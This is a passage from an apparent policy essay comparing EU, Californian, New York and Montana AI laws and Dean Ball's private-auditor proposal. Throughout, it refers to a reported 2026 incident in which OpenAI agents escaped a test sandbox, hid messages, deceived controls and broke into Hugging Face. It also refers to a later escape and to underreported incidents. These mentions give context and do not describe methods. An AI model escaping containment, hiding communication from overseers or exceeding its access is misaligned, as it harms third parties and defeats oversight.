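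Contracts are the weakest option here. OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, but ordinary customer agreements are not written to deal with attacks by AI models that the customer is testing. The operators of the other services were no better placed to negotiate protection. Contracts can help after an attack, as when OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security team access to its cyber models, but a developer cannot use them to get advance consent from strangers when nobody foresees that those strangers will be harmed. Insurance is somewhat better in principle, and requiring developers to carry it would interfere less with their methods than licensing them would. However, the events suggest that insurers would need access to test records that companies now keep private.

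Reputational pressure had a visible effect. By 7 August, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) was reporting that the affair was costing OpenAI millions. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause and new security rules, which OpenAI had adopted without a government order. Libertarians can fairly point out that the company changed its conduct months before California filed suit, though fifteen attorneys general had also written to it by then.

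California alleges that another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after these improvements. OpenAI detected this escape within minutes, compared with a week for the July attack, but the training run continued for two more hours before people stopped it. OpenAI had published 27 incidents, but California says it admitted 80 to investigators. If the state can prove this, the gap damages the reply more than the September escape does, because customers and investors can punish only what they hear about, and the larger number emerged through an official investigation.

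The remaining reply is that the danger is exaggerated. Ball complains that most libertarians who share his fear of the state make this argument, in ever more elaborate versions. They can point to the small damage at Hugging Face. But OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, says it might be the last one we get. OpenAI sells security products and has some interest in an impressive story, but Hugging Face's own records confirm that the agents got in. After July, it is hard to maintain that AI agents can't carry out a serious intrusion on their own. Five datasets are still very far from $5 trillion, though, and it remains reasonable to doubt damage on that scale.

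### Compact's criticism of Ball

Compact magazine's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* attacks Ball's position from another side. Classical liberals usually defend free enterprise on the grounds that competition makes everyone richer and state intervention leads towards tyranny. The article argues that the AI industry's own leaders undermine both claims. They say their technology may create a permanent underclass, and many of them take seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world. If a private company might build one, leaving companies alone could produce the central control that classical liberals fear from the state.

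The article finds this tension in Ball's own essay. As a classical liberal, he is intrigued by the possibility that AI could one day perform many of the state's core functions, but the conservative in him distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world". Compact asks why a classical liberal would not distrust such a project too.

In a reply that the magazine added to the article, Ball said he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was imposed on many people and which a reasonable person at the time might have opposed, but which he thinks turned out for the better. The comparison explains his uncertainty but does not fully answer the criticism. Factory workers gained much of their protection from laws and unions that developed alongside the new industry, so the good outcome he relies on was due partly to public enforcement.

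Compact's argument is also more speculative than the case for policing break-ins. In July a private company could not control its own agents, which is very different from using them to control the world. But the criticism does identify a gap in Ball's four reasons, which all concern catastrophes and the state's reaction to them. A company could come to dominate other people in the republican sense without ever causing a catastrophe.

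## Oversight under published law: the EU AI Act and American state laws

The EU AI Act already had rules for frontier models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August, three weeks after the attack began. The Act is much longer and stronger than the laws that California and New York have passed for the same companies. All three laws consist mostly of general rules published in advance, as Locke and Hayek wanted, so they are a fair test of whether a state can oversee frontier AI without acquiring arbitrary power.

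### What the European Commission may do

The Act calls these systems general-purpose AI models and the companies that supply them providers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of computing work.

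The Commission acts through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate from questions to recall:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds: the company's answers were not enough to judge compliance, or the office is investigating a systemic risk.
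3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses any of these requests.

A company that refuses a request under the third power can be fined. The condition for requesting a recall is also loose. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it may request a recall "where necessary and appropriate". A company could work out from the Act what it has to document, but not what would get its model recalled.

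The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets one maximum for every kind of breach. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to firms with turnover below €500 million, and the smaller the firm, the larger the share of turnover it represents. A provider with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its turnover, although Article 101 requires the fine to be proportionate.

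The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's trained parameters and the machines that host it, with up to as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This stops the company from studying the evaluation and preparing its model to pass, but it also leaves the company without its own record if it later suspects misuse of that access.

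Under these rules, a provider may release a model without prior approval, but the regulation contains an emergency power that can work in a similar way. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first look.

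### How the law restrains the Commission

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents cited against it, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file, except the authorities' internal papers, under confidentiality terms. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, though each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

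The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Its judges can therefore replace the Commission's amount with the one they think is right, rather than only check that officials followed the procedure.

Companies have weaker protection against a market ban. Article 94 of the Act applies the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards. A company can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, but the challenge does not suspend the decision, so the model stays off the market unless a judge orders otherwise. If a new model is out of date within a year, a developer could win its case and still lose most of the model's value.

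The emergency power can still be legitimate. The third premise of the enforcement argument is that a public authority can prevent much of the harm, and an authority could not do that if it had to finish a long exchange of documents while a model was attacking hospitals. But an official's first impression counts for more under this power than anywhere else in the Act, and how quickly a court can hear an urgent challenge matters more there than the 21 days and 50 pages.

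Locke would have had a more basic objection, because he wanted different people to make the laws and carry them out. The Commission proposed the Act, adopted the detailed rules for its own investigations, conducts those investigations and decides the fines. The European Parliament and the member states passed the Act, and the Commission's decisions can be appealed to the Court, which has the final say. But the Commission still holds several roles that a stricter separation of powers would divide.

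The Commission can also put pressure on companies in a subtler way that the fining rules do not cover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta is the best-known company that did not sign. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. An agency may reasonably look harder at a company that has not explained how it complies, but a code is less voluntary if refusing to sign it brings more scrutiny. No court reviews the decision to ask one company more questions than another.

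### Enforcement so far

The Commission began by asking companies for information, and made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

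The tone sharpened in September, when a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as telling providers that it was "high time" to put their house in order and adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A public reminder of a legal power comes close to jawboning when the official names no breach and providers have to guess what would satisfy him. Such a reminder is not necessarily jawboning, though, since the law is public.

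On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what a reporting duty can achieve.

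She said information requests were the usual first step and formal investigations could follow. By then the Commission had used its power to request information, and its spokesman had mentioned its power to order a recall, but it had not announced a fine or a recall.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers the July attack. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier replies in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

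The Commission's argument is reasonable, because Article 2 does not exempt tests in real-world conditions and an agent that has reached another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. But OpenAI intended an isolated test, and it is awkward for an accident to change the legal category of the activity that led to it. The lawmakers' reading protects the freedom to do research from Brussels, but gives strangers less protection from the researchers than Regnier's does. A judge will probably have to choose between them. Until then, developers cannot be sure whether European rules apply to their test environments. The law therefore fails Hayek's test, that people can know a rule in advance, for the kind of testing in which the largest accident so far occurred.

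The practical limits on the Commission are at least as important. AFP counted about 125 staff at the office, while Agence Europe reported 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. A report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. A legal right of access may therefore be worth little if another government controls the model's export. Thin staffing is also a poor safeguard against state power, because an agency with few engineers can still order a recall and is more likely to order the wrong one.

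### The Act's limits on governments

Most of the Act regulates how people use AI systems, including how public authorities use them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. It also bars police from predicting that a person will commit a crime based only on a profile or personality traits. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists two more banned practices: untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

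These bans protect liberty in its plainest sense, since they protect citizens from abuses that their own government is often the one likely to commit. They are also a counterexample to the libertarian expectation that any AI law will strengthen the state, because they are laws that limit what public authorities can do. How much protection they provide depends on their exceptions.

Live facial recognition shows the pattern. The Act forbids police to identify people in public places by their faces or other bodily features in real time, and then allows it for three purposes:

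- finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when the police have 24 hours to apply and must stop and delete the data if they are refused. These rules are real constraints, but a city has to install the cameras and software before its police need to find a missing child or a terrorist. The city could then use the same equipment for forbidden purposes, and a later parliament can amend the list of crimes that permit its use faster than the city can remove the cameras.

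The ban on live identification does not cover searches of recorded footage. The Act classes such searches as "high-risk", which means they are permitted under conditions, and the EU has postponed those conditions. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow. Employers and insurers received the same delay. Developers of frontier models, however, have been subject to enforcement since August 2026, while police forces using AI were given sixteen more months. Even after the duties take effect, police and migration authorities will register many of their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Similarly, the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not border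 posts or police stations.

The widest exception, Article 2(3), exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The EU had limited choice, because its treaties leave national security to each member state. Other law still applies, including national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. In cases about telephone and internet records, the Court of Justice has held that a government ordering private companies to keep data cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The Act would apply if a police force used a military system against ordinary crime.

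Still, the exceptions are largest where abuse would do the most damage. An intelligence service that scored citizens for political loyalty would argue that the Act did not apply to it, and its secrecy would make that hard to contest. Each member state also decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The bans therefore protect people well against a town council, an employer or an ordinary police force, but people whose government decided to spy on its opponents would have to rely on courts and laws that existed before the Act.

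### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws require less than the EU AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and the part outside evaluators played in it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters because an unreleased model did most of the work in July.

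New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought most of the text close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
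|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
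| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for staff who manage the most serious risks | General state labour law |
| Power to block a model as too dangerous | None | None |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just at the $500 million threshold, while the EU could fine it 3%. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit probably deter developers more than the fine does.

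California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but when OpenAI's agents hid messages and attacked another company in July, nobody was injured. The clause that fits the attack best covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have argued that SB 53 did not require a report.

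The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and may not punish covered employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who noticed the agents' messages while repairing OpenAI's server might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

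Both statutes leave developers to describe their own safety work. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to state oversight. An auditor could have compared OpenAI's account of its containment with the containment itself. How much an audit protects people depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor can see internal tests as well as published documents, and what happens after a bad result. If a company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, passing the audit is weak evidence that its safety work is sound. California has also legislated on auditors, and its legislation gives private bodies a larger role.

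### Objections to disclosure laws

Opponents of these laws argue that they compel speech. The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak, and a safety framework is partly an opinion about remote and disputed dangers. Opponents can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

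Defenders rely on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court gave states more room to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising. Incident reports seem fairly safe under this approach because whether a break-in happened is a matter of fact. A published framework is harder to classify. SB 53 does not tell a company which risks to consider likely, which helps the state's case, but it does require the company to publish a position on catastrophic risk. A court could therefore uphold the reporting requirement and strike down the framework requirement.

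The same freedom gives developers a reason to promise little, because SB 53 punishes a developer that breaks its own framework. A careful company that commits itself to ten specific tests can be penalized for missing any of them, while a rival that promises only "appropriate testing" would rarely be in violation. A minimum standard set by the state would remedy this, but opponents of stronger oversight want to avoid such a standard.

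Other objections concern small developers. Compliance costs a start-up a larger share of its income than it costs Google, and the largest companies may welcome rules they already follow, as when Anthropic supported SB 53. Economists usually describe regulatory capture this way, with an industry bending its regulator to its own advantage. But the American laws mainly burden the incumbents and exempt nearly everyone else, so they do little to keep newcomers out. Capture is more of a risk later, because the few people who understand these models well enough to regulate them mostly work for the developers or hope to, and the threshold can be lowered to cover smaller companies once the agency exists.

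The threshold reflects a choice between regulating models and regulating companies. The EU bases its threshold on how much computing power went into a model. That is easy to measure, but the threshold quickly becomes outdated, and a developer can improve a model after training in ways that the measure misses. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for basing the threshold on the company instead, for example on its spending on AI research. OpenAI's failures in July give their argument some support, because inspecting the finished model would not have revealed the problems with the company's servers, its staff's communication or its decision to resume testing.

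California and New York combine the two approaches but measure a company's size by its revenue. This protects small firms, because revenue is a better measure than spending of what a company can afford. But a laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a very capable model while having almost no customers. It would then escape most of the duties, although its model could do as much harm as a competitor's. Spending would be a better measure of what a company can build.

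Finally, many people object that one state should not govern the rest. A framework published for Californians is visible to everyone, and no developer will run a separate safety programme for each state. Texans therefore live with rules made by legislators they cannot vote out, which counts as domination on the democratic account. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it changed how farmers in other states raised pigs. Texans also live with the decisions of OpenAI's managers, whom they cannot vote out either. A duty to publish takes away none of Texans' choices, and they may learn something useful from what is published. The objection would be much stronger if California could stop a model's release.

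### Federal pre-emption

Congress could end this dispute by pre-emption, which means displacing state laws with a federal one, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, proposing to bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection.

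Under that line, SB 53, which tells developers in advance what to publish, would probably not survive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack would have a better chance because it rests on general law. Developers would lose a precise rule and keep the vague ones, unless Congress wrote a precise replacement.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty different state laws could cost developers a great deal without protecting anyone better. They also argue that because AI development affects the whole country, Congress represents the people affected better than any single state legislature does. Opponents repeat Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 argument that one state can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. They add that removing state laws before a federal law exists would leave no rules specific to AI.

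Regulation by many states could protect pluralist freedom or merely multiply controls, depending mainly on whether each state can refuse a model. Suppose that all fifty states licensed models and that each wrongly refused 2% of harmless ones, independently of the others. All fifty would approve a harmless model only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). In practice the refusals would overlap, and a company might still sell in the states that approved. But the developer of an open-weight model would need every state's consent, because published weights can't be kept out of particular states.

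Disclosure does not multiply in this way. A second state's reporting rule adds paperwork, and a third adds less if the forms are similar, as California's and New York's largely are. Having several enforcers also has some value, since one attorney general can pursue an incident that another ignores because the company is a large local employer. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, while the federal government had no comparable law to enforce. California has also tried to limit duplication by overriding new local ordinances on catastrophic AI risk and by accepting an equivalent federal incident report in place of its own. The present handful of state laws therefore looks compatible with pluralism, though fifty licensing agencies would not be.

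### The five questions

The EU AI Act protects the freedom of anyone a dangerous model might harm, and of citizens a government might score or track. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has protected people against AI-generated sexual images made without their consent. Such images are a very clear case of one person wronging another, so protecting people from them fits the enforcement argument well. The copyright requests protect authors' economic rights rather than their freedom. Those rights may deserve protection, but training a model on a novel does not stop the novelist from doing anything. The American laws protect possible victims of a catastrophe, and Hugging Face's losses were far too small to count as one.

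The California and New York laws give those states information and the power to impose modest penalties. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission examine a company's most valuable secrets and bar a model from a market of about 450 million people. The Commission has used little of this power. On the republican view of freedom, the unused power would still matter, because a developer that depends on European customers already has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission.

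The American statutes are narrow and give officials little discretion to abuse. EU law limits regulators' power to impose fines well, but limits their power to impose emergency bans less well. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" should become more precise as the EU's Court of Justice decides cases, but there are no such cases yet.

**Who can contest its use?** Companies can contest almost everything, but the public has fewer options. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court over the new ban on sexual images. The AI Office also accepts complaints and whistleblower reports about general-purpose models, but it decides what to do with them. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the penalties. An official who neglects the law is therefore harder to challenge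 than one who applies it too strictly. Benifei wants the AI Office to have operational independence for this reason. The office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington, and if it quietly dropped an investigation, a court would have nothing to review.

**Do many independent developers and users remain?** Most developers fall below the thresholds, and the EU exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some of the paperwork. Powerful open-weight models are harder to oversee because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours. The Commission could effectively restrict an open-weight model only before its release, when there is least evidence about what it does. A conscientious authority would be tempted to use the emergency power early against open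 models and to wait with closed ones, even though the Act subjects both to the same recall.

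## Laws that keep the state at a distance: the right to compute and private auditors

In April 2025 Montana adopted a law that regulates governments instead of AI companies. A state or local body that wants to restrict computing must prove that the restriction is necessary. California has since tried another way of limiting officials' role, in which private auditors inspect AI developers and the state checks the auditors.

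### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. It defines these broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and analog tools, so a downloaded AI model qualifies. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which the Act defines as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that milder measures cannot achieve. The technology trade association NetChoice, in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), describes the same test in a similar bill as strict scrutiny. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict fundamental rights such as speech, and governments often fail it.

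Suppose a Montana county found that a few residents had used an AI model to forge bank letters, and it banned everyone from running such models at home. Preventing fraud is a compelling interest under the Act, but the county could have prosecuted only the forgers, so the ban would probably fail. A rule against forging bank letters with AI would probably pass.

The Act lists four compelling interests and leaves room for others:

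- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing or ending nuisances, such as noise, from data centres.

The list doesn't include catastrophic risk, though a court would surely accept preventing mass death as an interest of the highest order. A regulator would have more trouble with the word "demonstrably", because the evidence for such a risk is mostly tests and forecasts. A duty to publish safety plans, like California's, would probably survive because it leaves developers free to use their machines. A rule requiring approval before training would have to pass the full test. An earlier draft in the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in public health or safety. Legislators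 dropped that limit, which gave governments more grounds for restricting computing.

The Act places only one duty on users of AI. An operator that lets AI control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but can do so after it starts using the system. Legislators replaced a shutdown requirement for AI-controlled infrastructure with this policy, although the title listed in Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) still refers to shutdowns. A working off switch would have protected people who depend on a power station better than a written policy.

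The Act does not bind the federal government, the government most likely to restrict frontier AI. It also protects only lawful purposes, so a legislature could try to avoid the test by criminalizing a particular use of AI.

### The lawsuit in Missoula

The first known attempt to enforce the Act in court concerns a data centre of 850 square feet. In October 2026 the Missoula City Council widened its zoning code's definition of a data centre. The change essentially prohibited data centres in the city apart from some small-scale uses, according to KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees, sued in November. It complies with the new rules today but wants to add a separate building for more computers. The company says the building would cause no noise, smell or other nuisance, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's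 *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The city replies that the Act doesn't give data centre companies the right to locate wherever they want.

In MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026), the company's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees that large data centres need strict rules but asks the city to treat small local businesses differently. The case may therefore depend on how well the ordinance fits its purpose. A judge could accept the city's reasons for keeping out a huge complex and still find that they do not justify stopping CubCloud. The city had not yet received the lawsuit when it made its statement, so a ruling may be a long way off.

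If CubCloud wins, a company will gain freedom because the state overruled a town, which is awkward for a pluralist, who values self-government by communities as well as the independence of firms. Drew's *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation* describes how Missoula County imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres in July while it rewrote its rules. KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers* reports that the commissioners have asked legislators to amend the Act to preserve their zoning powers. The Act applies the same test to data centres as to software that someone runs at home, although neighbours have a stronger claim to decide about a data centre because it uses their town's water and electricity.

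The protection could also be short-lived, because one legislature cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute. State senator Ellie Boldman has requested a bill for the 2027 session that would ban large data centres throughout Montana (Boldman, 2026, *Montana should be first to ban data centers*). To get round the risk of repeal, the Act declares that the right already exists in the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression, but a court need not agree.

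Similar bills have made little progress elsewhere. Most follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action warns that states enacted more than 100 laws on AI and related technologies in 2025, and that many will lead to micromanagement of developers and users.

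In January 2026, New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, which would have been much harder to repeal than a statute, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). An ordinary bill there went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Ohio's bill would go further than Montana's by also protecting the development and deployment of computing resources. A House committee approved an amended version in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. The Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), which opposes state laws that weaken local government, also tracked bills in South Carolina and Virginia. In late April, LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) did not list either bill as moving or failed.

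### Permission beforehand or liability afterwards

In *Technologies of Freedom* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool argued that anyone should be free to publish, and that the state should enforce its laws after publication instead of restraining publishers in advance. American law had long treated printers this way, but it licensed broadcasters because frequencies were scarce. Pool feared that as print moved onto electronic networks, it would become subject to the rules for broadcasting.

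The timing matters because it changes what officials have to prove. Officials who approve products in advance can refuse one without identifying a victim. They also risk blame for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something useful, since nobody sees what they have missed. If the state acts only after a harm has occurred, it has to identify who did what to whom and persuade a court.

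Adam Thierer extended this argument from publishing to technology in general in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks governments should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Montana's Act turns a similar presumption into law. But supporters of oversight believe they have made such a case about frontier AI, so Thierer's rule doesn't settle the central dispute.

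In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that requiring prior approval can make people less safe. In his view, people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that demands proof of safety before any trial prevents them from learning it. The rule also denies people whatever protection the new technology would have provided. For example, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July attack, and few officials reviewing that model in advance would have listed this among its benefits.

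People learn from trial and error only if they survive the error, notice it and correct it. The damage in July was small enough to survive, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May and resumed testing without understanding them. Approval before release would not have helped either, because the accident happened during a test. To prevent it, an official would have needed power over the test itself, which would intrude much more on research.

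Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives a more exact way to choose between liability and regulation. Shavell argued that liability works better where companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that it is cheaper to run because courts act only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better where a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or where victims might never sue. All four points apply to frontier AI. Developers know their models best, and most uses of a model harm nobody. But the damage could exceed a developer's assets, and victims may not notice it, as two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not. Pool's rule therefore suits ordinary harms such as fraud much better than the rare disasters that most worry supporters of oversight.

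### Ball's market for private regulators

Dean Ball accepts a narrow role for the state, partly because he expects officials to seize a larger one if nobody defines it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) looks for an alternative to both a central regulator and the courts. He worries that AI companies would capture a regulator. He also worries that it would give doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, all of whom stand to lose business to AI, a single powerful office to lobby for restrictions. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional review every piece of AI advice. Ball wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly.

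He also opposes suing developers when their customers misuse a model. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. Lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people, too. By the estimates he cites, about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

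His alternative would work as follows.

1. A legislature creates a commission. Some members sit on it because of the public office they hold, and elected politicians appoint the others.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry. Ball wants several, so that they compete.
3. A developer that chooses to take part picks one of these bodies, meets its published standards for safety and security, and undergoes an audit every year.
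4. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that others cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. A developer that breaks the standards can lose this protection.
6. If a private body ignores such breaches, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses protection at once.

The last rule is Ball's answer to the fear that developers will all choose the most lenient auditor. If companies A and B share a lenient auditor and B's poorly supervised model causes a disaster, the commission closes the auditor down and A loses its protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients.

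Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it may also be too drastic to use. If one auditor had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits on the same day, and a commission might look for excuses not to do it. There are also few frontier companies, so an auditor may depend heavily on each client. An auditor with two equally large clients loses half its income if it fails one of them.

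The protection covers misuse by customers, not harm from a developer's own use of its models. More than a year before the July attack on Hugging Face, Ball argued that if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people online, its developer should probably be liable. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI even if OpenAI had been certified.

The scheme has more trouble with misuse on a huge scale. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, an expected liability of $8 billion was already too little to make the developer buy a $20 billion precaution. Full protection would cut that liability to zero. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million, but this would only restore the $8 billion liability. Either way, the developer will buy the precaution only if its auditor requires it.

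People who never agreed to the scheme would also lose some of their right to sue AI developers. The vaccine programme restricts lawsuits but compensates the injured. Ball's proposal has no compensation fund, and a victim of fraud committed with a certified model could sue only the fraudster, who might never be found.

### What California signed

California adopted Ball's idea of private auditors but not the protection from lawsuits that he proposed. The link is fairly direct, because the sponsor of the state's bill, SB 813, was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. The January 2026 version, summarised in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), still included a dedicated commission. An earlier version appears to have offered developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025).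 The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 had neither feature.

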